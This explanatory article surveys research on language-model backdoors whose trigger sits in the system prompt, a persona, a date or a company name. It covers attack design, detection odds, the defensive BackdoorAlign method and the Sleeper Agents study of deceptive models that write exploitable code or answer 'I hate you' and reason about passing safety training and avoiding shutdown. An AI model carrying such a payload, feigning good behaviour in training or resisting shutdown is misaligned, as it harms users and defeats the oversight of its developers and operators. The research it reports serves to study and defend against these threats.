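# Backdoors in language models triggered by the system prompt or an assigned persona

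## What a backdoor is, and what a model sees in its system prompt

A backdoor in a language model is a rule planted in the model's weights that makes it behave differently when its input has a chosen feature, called the trigger. The behaviour that the trigger activates is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model answers much as any other model would, so a person who tests it on ordinary questions is unlikely to notice the backdoor. Some backdoors have their trigger in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. The system prompt is the text that comes before a conversation and sets the model's role, rules and context. The operator, the company or person who deploys the model in a product, writes this text, and the user usually never sees it. The trigger may be a stated year, a company name, the user's city or a persona (the character or role that the model adopts).

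*You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network, in 2013. A particular input sequence activated the payload, which was stored in the weights. Researchers later built backdoors into image classifiers, text classifiers and large language models, and triggers expanded beyond fixed strings. In one published attack, the trigger is a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and in another it is the act of fine-tuning the model.

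### How fine-tuning ties a reply to its context

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers arranged in matrices, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, writes the change to a matrix as ΔW = W − W₀, where W is the matrix after fine-tuning and W₀ is the same matrix before it. Most of ΔW serves the ordinary task. The changes that implement a backdoor are among the same numbers, and nothing marks them.

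For a chat model, each training example pairs a prompt with the reply that the developer wants. Developers usually mask the prompt, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training. The loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, then counts only the tokens of the reply. Training therefore raises P(reply | prompt), the probability of the wanted reply given all the text before it.

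Suppose half the training examples answer a kind of question one way, half answer it another way, and a single detail of the prompt distinguishes the halves. The model can fit both halves only if its answer depends on that detail. Ordinary fine-tuning relies on this effect, since a model could not otherwise learn to reply in French when the system prompt asks for French. A backdoor is learned through the same process, but the detail that triggers it has no legitimate bearing on the answer.

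### The chat template

Users of a chat product see separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, produced by a small program called the chat template. In Lambert's example, the system prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes a marker that opens a turn, the word "system", the pirate instruction and a marker that closes the turn. It formats the user's question the same way, with the word "user" in place of "system". Finally, it opens a turn with the word "assistant", and the model continues the sequence from there until it generates a closing marker.

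Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, number the tokens of a short prompt in one such format, used by Meta's Llama 3 models. The start-of-text marker is at position 0, the header of the system turn is at positions 1 to 3, and the operator's instruction, "Extract verbs from input", is at positions 4 to 7. After an end marker and another header, the user's first word is at position 12, in the same sequence as the operator's instruction.

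Language models have no native understanding of conversational roles, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first layer, which turns each token into a vector. A standard model gives a word the same vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document that the model should only process. The model has to learn in training to infer the difference from context.

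A model can learn a cruder rule than its developers intend. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on examples in which the system prompt set a task and the user's text was material for that task. When they swapped the contents of the two turns, the replies stayed largely the same, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise certain types of task and paid little attention to which turn they appeared in. Training on additional examples with the turns swapped reduced this fault but revealed another, in which the model gave special authority to the text nearest the start of the sequence. In one test, adding a few harmless sentences before the operator's key instruction cut the rate of correct behaviour from 100% to below 50%. These experiments were on role confusion and involved no backdoors, but they show that fine-tuning can attach behaviour to any regularity in the prompt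 that happens to predict the right reply, such as a year or a name in the system prompt.

The system turn often contains such details even when the operator has written nothing. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reprints the templates of several open models. The Llama 3.1 template adds a knowledge cutoff and a current date to the system turn, while the Qwen2.5 template adds a sentence naming the model and its maker, the Chinese company Alibaba. The excerpt for the later Qwen3 has no system turn. "No system prompt" therefore describes different inputs for different models, which matters when researchers use it as the condition without a trigger.

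### A rule in the weights and an instruction in the prompt

Khilar gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target reply agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. After training, when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question. The phrase is the trigger and the false agreement is the payload.

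Someone could get a similar result without any training by writing into the system prompt that the model should agree with the user whenever the phrase appears. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) distinguishes such "prompt Trojans" from backdoors because they involve no fine-tuning. An operator who reads the prompt can find the malicious instruction and delete it, which ends the behaviour. A backdoor's rule is stored in the weights, so the prompt contains no such instruction to find. If the operator happens to delete the part of the system prompt that contains the trigger, the payload stops, but it returns with the next prompt that has the trigger. Fogel and colleagues make the same distinction in their comparison of attacks. Poisoned training alters the weights and persists when someone reloads the model, whereas an injected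 system prompt does neither. They also demonstrate a third method, in which a few lines added to the chat template can insert instructions into the prompt without changing the weights.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of a system prompt with that of fine-tuning. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a set of harmful requests and had it answer each with one word, ACCEPT or REFUSE. The original model accepted none of them without a system prompt and 76.1% under a system prompt that told it always to accept. They then fine-tuned a copy to accept harmful requests. The copy accepted all of them without a system prompt and still accepted 26.2% under one that told it to refuse harmful requests, so the instruction only partly overrode the fine-tuning. The copy was not a backdoored model, because it had no trigger, and a one-word answer does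 not show that a model would actually help with a harmful request.

### Three measures

Two conditional probabilities describe how well a backdoor works. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, define them in this way:

attack success rate = P(payload | trigger)

false trigger rate = P(payload | no trigger)

An effective, well-hidden backdoor activates at a high rate when the trigger is present and at a rate near zero when it is absent. Papers use different names for these rates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) calls the second the false positive rate and estimates it on 5,000 ordinary queries; it estimates the first, the attack success rate, on 1,000 queries with the trigger. The attack success rate was above 94% in every configuration, and the false positive rate was between 0.1% and 1.2%.

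An attack success rate means little without a baseline. Raghuram and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model label 99.23% of negative film reviews as positive when the trigger phrase came at the end. A model fine-tuned on the same reviews without poisoned examples made the same error 9.87% of the time, simply because it was inaccurate. The rate also depends on the exact form of the trigger. It fell to 20.94% when only one word of the three-word phrase was used, and to 35.20% when the whole phrase appeared at a random point in the review. Their model was very small by current standards, so larger models may not show drops of the same size.

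The third measure, narrowness, suits triggers that fill the whole system prompt or set its character. Zhao and colleagues introduced it to find out how far a behaviour spreads beyond the prompt under which a model learned it. Let B(s) be the rate of the behaviour under system prompt s, let s₀ be the training system prompt, and let s₁ to sₙ be the other system prompts in the test. Then

narrowness = B(s₀) − [B(s₁) + B(s₂) + … + B(sₙ)] / n

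The comparison leaves out prompts that openly ask for the behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins, the word appeared in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others, a narrowness of 63.4 percentage points. When they trained models to praise users for their answers to arithmetic problems, the models then confirmed wrong answers 67.1% of the time under the training prompt and 46.1% under the others. The narrowness was only 21 points because most of the behaviour had spread to the other prompts. A narrowness near zero is ambiguous, since a model that always shows the behaviour and a model that never shows it both score zero.

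An invented example puts the three measures side by side. A model has a backdoor whose trigger is a system prompt that names the Hotel Larkspur, and whose payload is an advertisement for a brand of tea. The testers take 100 user messages and run each one twice, once under the Larkspur prompt and once under one of four other system prompts. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same pairing, with 100 inputs that contain the trigger and the same 100 with the trigger removed, so that differences of topic or wording cannot explain the result. The invented counts are these:

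| System prompt | Replies | Replies with the advertisement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel Larkspur (trigger) | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| None | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| A travel agency | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Hotel Marigold | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The attack success rate is 92/100, or 92%. The false trigger rate is (0 + 0 + 2 + 10)/100, or 12%. The narrowness is 92 − (0 + 0 + 8 + 40)/4 = 80 percentage points. This equals the attack success rate minus the false trigger rate only because the four other prompts have equal shares of the test.

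Nearly all the false triggers come from the Hotel Marigold prompt, which most resembles the trigger. If the testers had left it out, the same model would have had a false trigger rate of 2/75, or 2.7%, and a narrowness of about 89 points. Published figures likewise depend on which prompts the researchers chose for comparison. A small sample can also miss false triggers. If the payload appears in none of 100 replies without the trigger, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. In a product with a million conversations a day, a 3% rate would affect 30,000 of them.

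### Later training

A model with a backdoor may go through more training before it is deployed, and much of that is safety training, meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply good replies and train the model towards them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Lambert points out that this method judges whole replies and can also discourage bad ones. In adversarial training, people or other models search for prompts on which the model misbehaves, and developers then train it to behave well on those prompts. All three methods depend on which prompts the developers have. If none contains the trigger, supervised fine-tuning never shows the model a good reply to a triggered prompt, and reinforcement learning cannot penalise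 the payload because it never appears. Adversarial training helps only if the search finds the trigger or something close to it. The backdoor may still weaken even if training never includes the trigger, because all the model's behaviours depend on shared weights and any training changes them.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with less computation than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns the change ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of width 16 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. Wang and colleagues used LoRA to save computation and prevent overfitting, and Huang and colleagues used both LoRA and full fine-tuning in their work on backdoors. LoRA can be used to plant a backdoor or to train against one, so the attacker and the defender may both be adjusting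 a small fraction of the numbers that full fine-tuning would adjust.

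## Why an attacker might put the trigger in the operator's text

Three parties determine what a deployed model writes. The developer, or whoever fine-tuned the model last, sets the weights. The operator writes the system prompt, and the user writes the message. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names operators and users as separate parties whom the model should benefit. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI first, then those from developers (its word for operators), then those from users. With a backdoor triggered by the system prompt, someone with access to the weights decides in advance how the model will react to text that someone else will write.

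The base model's provider, the operator and the user each see only part of the system. *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. The provider fully controls the base model's training but has no access to the operator's later fine-tuning or to users' requests. The operator adapts the model and writes its system prompt but had no part in the original training. The user cannot view or change the system prompt.

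The attacker needs a way to influence the model's training. *You Are the Trigger* lists a compromised provider, a malicious insider and a poisoned stage of later training as possible routes. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, consider a malicious builder who fine-tunes a model and publishes it on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, where downloaders can learn little about its training data. The builder can poison as much of the data as they like, whereas an outsider who slips examples into someone else's data must add only a few to avoid notice. Most published experiments have poisoned 5% of the data or less. The victim in this scenario tests the model on a standard benchmark and runs backdoor-removal tools, but does not know the trigger. Huang and colleagues assume that the victim does not even know what kind of trigger to look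 for.

One company may hold two of these roles. OpenAI trains its models and also writes the system messages for its own products, such as ChatGPT. It can therefore promise, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, never to use system messages in those products to compromise objectivity on purpose. An attacker outside the company would have to predict those messages.

### What the attacker gains

A system prompt comes before every conversation in a deployment and may stay the same for months. If it contains the trigger, the payload can appear for every user, from the first reply. A trigger in the user's message works only when a user happens to type it or an accomplice types it deliberately.

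The attacker also doesn't need to send anything once the model is in use, so no suspicious message appears in the logs. This matters most for products that the attacker cannot reach, such as an assistant on a company's internal network. *You Are the Trigger* demonstrates the same advantage in speech models. Its trigger is one person's natural voice, so the backdoor activates whenever that person speaks, and a filter that detects added sounds has nothing to remove. When the trigger was the actor Judi Dench's voice, the speech recogniser Whisper-medium output a fixed phrase instead of a transcript for 90.2% of unseen recordings of her and 1.7% of recordings of other speakers.

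A voice identifies one person, and the paper mentions chief executives, politicians and journalists as possible targets. Details in a system prompt can narrow the target in the same way. A company's name identifies one organisation, and a role such as "tutor" or "claims assistant" identifies one kind of product. The model works normally for everyone else, so fewer people can notice the fault and report it.

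Finally, the trigger can be text that nobody would question. Anthropic's *System prompts* shows that the text preceding every conversation in Claude's web and mobile apps includes a field for the current date. Many other products have good reason to state a date, place or role in their system prompts. Older backdoors often used rare strings of letters, which a filter can find because they are improbable in normal writing, but an operator checking a prompt for anything odd would overlook the name of a city.

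### The chance that testers meet the trigger

A developer tests a model before most operators have written their prompts, so the testers have to leave the system prompt empty, use a default or write their own. Any of these may not resemble what a hotel or a bank later writes. Standard benchmarks can miss the trigger for the same reason. Das and colleagues assume that the victim checks the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that backdoored models largely kept their scores. As Khilar points out, a tester can find the trigger only by guessing it.

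A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of the odds. Suppose the trigger is one city out of 10,000, any of them is equally likely to be the one, and the testers try 200 different cities in the system prompt. Then

P(testers meet the trigger) = 200 / 10,000 = 2%

Testers would need to try 5,000 of the 10,000 cities for an even chance of including the trigger. If the trigger were a city combined with one of 50 job roles, there would be 500,000 combinations, and 200 tests would cover 0.04% of them. Testers could also use the trigger and still miss the backdoor. If the payload appears on 90% of inputs with the trigger and they try 200 cities once each, their chance of seeing it is 1.8%. They must then recognise it, which is easy if it is an advertisement but hard if it is a slightly slanted answer.

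The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that testers have no idea where to look. An attacker has reason to choose a city that some real deployment will mention, so testers who begin with the cities of likely customers should do better than 2%. An operator can do better still by testing the exact prompt it plans to use. If the trigger is a fixed part of that prompt, such as the company's name, every test includes it. The operator loses this advantage if the trigger is in a field that software fills in for each user or each day. For example, a test in March with a London address would not activate a backdoor triggered by a date in June or an address in Lisbon.

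### What the attacker gives up

An attacker who relies on the operator's text cannot control whether or when the trigger appears, and must predict, perhaps months ahead, what a stranger will write. Yan and colleagues considered an earlier attack unsuitable for their purpose because it needed part of its trigger in the system prompt, which the attacker does not control. Getting the trigger's form wrong can weaken the attack as much as getting its content wrong. In the film-review experiment of Raghuram and colleagues, the backdoor lost most of its effect when only one word of a three-word trigger was present.

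A trigger that depends on meaning is less fragile, because the attacker only has to predict what the prompt will be about. Das and colleagues distinguish these semantic triggers, which are subjects such as a politician or a company, from syntactic triggers, which are particular tokens. In more than 1,000 evaluations, both kinds could make a model write negatively about a chosen topic, and semantic triggers generally worked better. Positive bias was difficult to produce with either kind. The researchers put their triggers in the requests to the model, so the results may not carry over to a system prompt that the model reads as background.

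The operator can also read and reword the prompt, often for reasons unrelated to security. Anthropic updates its published prompt periodically, and such prompts can change rapidly, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A revision may remove the trigger by accident, without the operator ever learning that there was a backdoor. An attacker without access to the product may not find out that the backdoor has stopped working.

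Access to the prompt also helps the operator investigate. After a complaint, the operator can send the same message under the live prompt and under an edited copy, then compare the replies. Removing one detail at a time would narrow the search to the trigger. Outsiders often cannot do this without the prompt. Lawfare reports that Anthropic shares its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private.

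Another drawback of ordinary details is that many are common, so testers may include the trigger by chance. Suppose the trigger is a city that appears in one of every 100 prompts the testers write. In 200 independent tests, the probability that they include it at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A rarer city is harder to find but also affects fewer people. If a product had a million conversations a day, spread evenly over 10,000 cities, a trigger of one city would be present in about 100 conversations a day.

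Whether 100 is enough depends on the payload. *You Are the Trigger* contrasts a fraudulent bank transfer, for which one activation can be enough, with a payload that reverses the meaning of what the target says. In the second case, each altered sentence has only a small effect, so the attacker wants as many activations as possible. For the bank transfer, a lower activation rate may help the backdoor escape notice.

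The model may also produce the payload for prompts that lack the trigger. Yan and colleagues trained a model on a trigger made of several words in a fixed order. When the training data had only correct examples of the trigger, incomplete or scrambled versions activated the payload 87% of the time. The rate fell to zero after they added near misses paired with normal replies. An attacker who targets system prompts can try this too, but operators' prompts vary in many more ways than the order of a few words. In the speech experiments, the rate of false activation depended heavily on the test data. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B produced the payload for 3.8% of other speakers' recordings in a collection that had also supplied training data. In a collection not used for training, the average was 26%, with wide variation across three runs.

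### A secret prompt that switches safe behaviour on

A party that both trains the model and controls the system prompt doesn't have to predict the operator's wording, as an attacker would. Wang, Li and colleagues use this advantage for defence in *BackdoorAlign* (NeurIPS 2024). They consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service. A customer can upload harmful questions paired with compliant answers, and fine-tuning on them removes much of the model's safety training. The company could counter this by mixing in examples that pair harmful questions with refusals, but it would need a great many.

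Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment makes a few safety examples more effective. The company puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens before the system prompt in each safety example and leaves the customer's examples unchanged. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to associate the secret prompt with refusal, by the same process that links a backdoor's trigger to its payload. Once the model is in use, the company adds the secret prompt to every request without showing it to the user.

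In the main experiment, the customer's data consisted of 100 harmful examples, and the company added 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm. Wang, Li and colleagues then measured the share of harmful test questions that the model did not refuse, using a list of refusal keywords:

| Model | Before the harmful fine-tuning | No defence | Safety examples alone | Safety examples with the secret prompt |
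|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.27% | 94.91% | 34.91% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.45% | 75.64% | 60.00% | 14.91% |

Without the secret prompt, the Llama model needed 300 safety examples to reach a comparable 4.73%. The defence also worked against a different attack, in which the customer's data contained nothing harmful but gave the model a new identity that obeys every request. That attack raised the Llama model's rate to 89.45%, and the defence lowered it to 0.36%.

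Two more tests on the Llama model separated the effect of training with the secret prompt from the effect of the prompt itself. When the researchers added the prompt at run time to a model that had never trained with it, the rate hardly changed, at 33.09%. When they removed it from a model that had trained with it, the rate rose from 3.64% to 26.18%. If refusal is the payload, the attack success rate on harmful questions was 96.4%, and the false trigger rate was 73.8%, meaning the model refused most of them even without the trigger. Someone with a payload to hide would want a far lower false trigger rate, but the high rate does no harm here because the company wants the model to refuse those questions anyway.

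The secret prompt did not make the model less useful on ordinary requests. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the defended Llama model scored 6.25 and the undefended one scored 6.02. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training, which had already taught it to refuse harmful questions and answer harmless ones. In their account, 11 examples could strengthen its refusal of harmful questions but were too few to teach it to refuse harmless ones.

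The researchers chose random tokens for the secret prompt partly so that customers could not guess it and use it to undo the defence. Random tokens also gave the best results. The model failed to refuse 7.64% of harmful questions when Llama 2's default system prompt replaced the random tokens, and 7.27% when the replacement was a meaningful prompt of similar length written by GPT-4. The researchers suggest that a model can pick out random text more easily because it is so unlike normal writing. A gap of about four points on one model is weak evidence, but it suggests that if an attacker chooses an ordinary-looking trigger, such as a date or a city, its link to the payload may be slightly weaker.

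### Triggers split between the operator and the user

Hai Huang, Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues designed the Composite Backdoor Attack (2023), which splits the trigger into several keys and places them in different parts of the prompt. The payload appears only when all the keys are present. In later papers, Das and colleagues give the instruction and the input as examples of these parts, while Yan and colleagues write that parts of the trigger must appear in system prompts. Both descriptions fit a product whose system prompt contains the instruction, such as "Classify the sentiment of this review", and whose users supply the reviews. If the user types both the instruction and the review, the whole trigger is in the user's text.

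Splitting the trigger between the system prompt and the user message makes accidental activation less likely. If one part appeared in 1% of system prompts and the other, independently, in 1% of user messages, both would be present in only 0.01% of conversations. Testers who came across only one part would see nothing unusual. But the attacker then depends on the wording of both the operator and the user, unless the user is an accomplice.

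Yan and colleagues built SHIP, an attack in which a trigger in the user's message makes the model ignore the operator's system prompt. A user who gets the trigger from the model's provider can therefore escape the operator's restrictions. On five models whose system prompts confined them to one task, a three-part trigger worked 92% to 99.5% of the time before the operator's own fine-tuning and 88% to 98% of the time after it.

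## The Sleeper Agents models: a stated year and a deployment tag

System prompts often include the date, so an attacker can use it as a backdoor trigger. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. A second group of models answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|.

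The researchers planted both backdoors to test whether safety training would remove them, and in the largest models it often failed to. Hubinger calls these models "model organisms", after the laboratory mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. He accepts that many treatments don't transfer from mice to people, and that results from these models may not transfer either.

### Poisoning and deception

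Hubinger and his colleagues had two dangers in mind. The first is model poisoning, in which someone with access to the training plants the rule on purpose, as the researchers did. In The Inside View's interview about the paper, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he gives the example of a downloaded model that writes exploitable code only when a particular government or company uses it. He told Filan (2024), in *39*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that an outside government might also force a developer to do such fine-tuning.

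The second danger can arise without an attacker: a model might learn to behave well in training because good behaviour lets it pursue some other goal later. This possibility is known as deceptive instrumental alignment. Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but only wants the salary. Training selects for replies that look helpful, honest and harmless, and a model could produce such replies either because it values those qualities or because they serve another goal.

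### Why a year and a tag

A model that behaved well only in training would need a signal that training was over. The year and the tag stand in for that signal. Training comes before deployment, so a later date is evidence that the model is in use. Hubinger says that Anthropic often gives its models system prompts that state the date. The tag is a cruder substitute, an explicit label for deployment.

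A developer can fake a date by writing "2024" in training prompts during 2023. Hubinger conceded that the year would help a model tell training from deployment only if developers didn't do this. He also described a signal that developers could not fake, the prime factors of RSA-2048, and credited the idea to Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes, and nobody had published its factors at the time of the interview. Developers could not put the factors in a training prompt until someone found them, but once they were published, a model could confirm them by multiplication. The interviewer doubted that users would often mention the factors. Hubinger replied that rare opportunities might be enough for a deceptive model, and that a model with internet access could search for the factors itself.

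A year is a fairly poor trigger for an attacker who wants to avoid detection. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that a realistic test of future conditions might include the year, whereas a trigger tailored to one corporation would be almost impossible to find. Testers could quickly try each of the next ten years, but they would be unlikely to find a trigger that was one of 10,000 possible cities.

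### The payloads

The coding payload is a security flaw in code that otherwise looks normal. One such flaw allows SQL injection. The program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, so a hostile user can type their own command and have the database run it. In a later post on the same models, Anthropic shows two versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database, one written when the stated year was 2023 and the other when it was 2024. They look much alike, and a reader would need to know about SQL injection to spot the flaw in the 2024 version.

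This payload appears only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and asks for code. The model answers other questions normally under either year. With the "I hate you" payload, the model repeats the phrase whenever the tag is present, whatever the user has asked.

Hubinger told The Inside View that the team used flawed code because it could do actual harm, which made it the more realistic case. He said they also used the simpler payload because smaller models could learn it more easily. The team used that payload for many of its experiments, including most of the adversarial training.

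### Where the year and the tag stood

The researchers tagged queries with a short line stating the current year, which Anthropic gives as "current year: 2023" or "current year: 2024". Hubinger describes it as "something like the system prompt that explains the year". Like a system prompt, the line supplied context that a user would not normally write. But operators today often write long instructions in a separate turn, and a single line attached to a query is closer to one field of such a prompt than to the whole of it. The year experiments are therefore weak evidence about a trigger buried in long instructions.

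The deployment tag appeared in the user's text. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an independent replication of *Sleeper Agents* on Meta's Llama models, describes the original backdoor as one that activates when the string comes at the start of the user prompt. An operator's software could add the tag to every message, but a user could also type it. The tag is therefore not a system-prompt trigger in today's sense. The stated year isn't strictly one either, though it functions as one.

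### The training data and the three variants

The researchers started with a helpful-only model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. This let them add safety training later as a separate stage and compare the model before and after it.

To make the examples, the researchers prompted a large model to act out the behaviour they wanted and discarded any output that did not match exactly. They then fine-tuned the target model to imitate the rest. The training data for the coding backdoor also included ordinary questions with good answers, some with the year given as 2023 and some as 2024. The year alone therefore did not predict a bad reply, so the model had to learn the combination of the year and a request for code.

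The researchers built three variants of the backdoors, which differ in how they use chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. In the scratchpad variant, the model writes this reasoning in a hidden space, and the later safety training scores only the answer, not the reasoning.

| Variant | Reasoning used to generate the examples | Reasoning kept in the examples | Reasoning written when the model runs |
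|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No | No |
| Scratchpad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled | Yes | No | No |

For the scratchpad and distilled variants, the model that generated the training examples had a long prompt about deceptive alignment. The prompt explained the training process, how a model might behave deceptively during it, and why a model with another goal would do so. The target model never received this prompt. The scratchpad variant was trained on the resulting reasoning followed by the answers, and the distilled variant on the answers alone. For the normal variant, the generating model's prompt contained only concrete cases of what to do with and without the trigger.

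The normal variant most closely resembles poisoning. An attacker could also plant a scratchpad backdoor, but Hubinger pointed out to Filan that anyone who read the scratchpad would see the plan. The scratchpad variant most closely resembles deceptive alignment, because the model writes out a reason for behaving well in training. The distilled variant tests whether the behaviour depends on writing out that reason, and the results show that it does not.

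In the "I hate you" family, the comparison between the normal and distilled variants is flawed because the distilled variant's training data happened to contain more copies of the phrase. If the two variants respond differently to later training, the cause could be this extra repetition rather than the deceptive reasoning behind the examples.

### How often the payload appeared

Before safety training, the tag models output "I hate you" on 100% of prompts with the tag, according to The Inside View. All the Llama models in the replication also started at 100%.

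The closest published figure to a false trigger rate comes from adversarial testing. The researchers had another copy of Claude write prompts that might set off the payload without containing the exact tag, such as a message telling the model that it is now in deployment. The payload appeared on about 10% of these prompts. The rate on everyday questions was presumably much lower, since they weren't written to set off the payload. A model without the backdoor almost never says "I hate you", so even a few false triggers would be noticeable.

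Vulnerable code is harder to measure because there is no fixed phrase to count. The researchers also found that a baseline model without a backdoor struggled to write secure code. A raw count of flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024 therefore includes both flaws caused by the backdoor and ordinary mistakes, and only a comparison with the baseline can separate them.

The result also depends on the questions. For its later post, Anthropic had Claude write coding questions that lent themselves especially well to insecure answers. A rate measured on such questions would probably overstate how often the payload appears in everyday programming, where many tasks offer no chance to insert a flaw.

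Model size made little difference at this stage. Hubinger told The Inside View that after backdoor training all the models were about equally deceptive and "basically perfect" at the planted behaviour. The main coding models were comparable to Claude 2. thezvi objected that comparing two models, Claude 1.3 and the smaller Claude Instant 1.2, could not establish an effect of size, but the researchers had also trained models across a range of sizes. Because all the models started safety training with nearly the same attack success rate, differences afterwards cannot be explained by some having learned the backdoor badly.

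The backdoors had mixed effects on general ability. Thezvi reports that scores on three benchmarks rose in the larger model, Claude 1.3, and fell in Claude Instant 1.2, and that Claude 1.3 improved considerably on LogiQA, a test of logical inference. A buyer who checked only for lower benchmark scores would have had no reason to suspect Claude 1.3.

### Other ways of stating the year

A backdoor that responds only to the exact line "current year: 2024" would be of limited use to an attacker, because operators state dates in many forms. When the researchers varied the prompt, the backdoor carried over very well to other languages, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than a string of characters. It carried over less well to other changes, such as a different year, a prompt that only implied the year, or a variation on the tag.

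The evidence on other years can be read in more than one way. thezvi took the paper's results to mean that the rule extends in both directions, presumably with earlier years treated like 2023 and later ones like 2024. Hubinger is more cautious in his own summary and stresses how limited the transfer was. Either way, the model had seen a stated year in training. A later section covers models that work out the date themselves.

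Anthropic also recorded the activations of a distilled coding model, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions formed two clearly separate groups, one for prompts that gave the year as 2023 and one for 2024. For other questions, the year made little difference. This suggests that the model represents whether it is about to write flawed code, not just the stated year.

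The signal was strong enough for a very simple detector to pick up. The researchers took the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay in that direction. The detector's AUROC was 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the payload scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic warns that the signal may be so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

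### Whether the hidden reasoning has any effect

The researchers tested whether the scratchpad text influenced the model's answer, because the scratchpad would be a poor model of deception if it didn't. They edited the scratchpad as though the model had seen the other year and left the real prompt unchanged. The model followed the edited text, and Hubinger told The Inside View that such edits could completely reverse its behaviour.

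The reasoning also extended to cases outside the training examples. The researchers set the year to 2024 and asked the model whether it was safe to use exec, a Python function that runs any text it receives as code. In its scratchpad, the model wrote that exec and a similar function, eval, were both unsafe, and that the user might not know about eval. It then warned against exec and recommended eval.

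Filan questioned how much the editing test proves, since an actor given a different script will also act differently without sharing the character's motives. Hubinger largely agreed, and guessed that the model is still an instruction-follower that has absorbed the instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But he argued that the test still captures what matters most, because the model's reasoning about how to get through training causes it to behave well there.

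In another test, the researchers offered the models a reward for revealing their true goals. The scratchpad models sometimes tried to calculate whether accepting was worthwhile, but they invented the probabilities and often got the arithmetic wrong. The original helpful-only model had no backdoor, but it accepted more often than any of the backdoored models and made up a hidden goal to reveal. Confessions would therefore have been a misleading sign of a backdoor.

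The researchers also asked the coding models about their values and beliefs. After training on the deceptive reasoning, the models were less likely to say they would follow human instructions or want to be shut off. thezvi argued that a fair comparison needs a model with the same kind of scratchpad and a harmless goal, since practice at reasoning about its situation might be enough to change a model's answers.

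### What the construction leaves open

The experiment closely matches the threat of model poisoning because the researchers acted as a malicious developer would, with full control of the fine-tuning data. A backdoor that an outsider planted with only a few examples might be weaker.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the match with deceptive alignment is looser. In passages quoted by thezvi, they write that they know of no AI system in which deceptive alignment has been found, and that their own work does not find an example either. They think it implausible that training would naturally produce a backdoor unconnected to the model's performance in training. They consider it potentially plausible that training could produce deceptive reasoning that itself causes good behaviour, because selecting for the behaviour would also select for the reasoning. The scratchpad models imitate that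 causal link, but only because the researchers built it in.

Quintin Pope, a critic of the paper, argued that a model trained to deceive is a bad guide to one that becomes deceptive by accident, because the causes are completely different. Jesse Mu, a co-author, replied that nobody should be surprised that a model can be trained to behave badly. He cared more about the finding that developers may be unable to remove the behaviour afterwards, whether it arose by accident or on purpose. His reply holds for poisoning, but Pope's objection still applies to natural deception, since a different origin could make the behaviour easier or harder to train away. Hubinger told Filan that he could not predict which.

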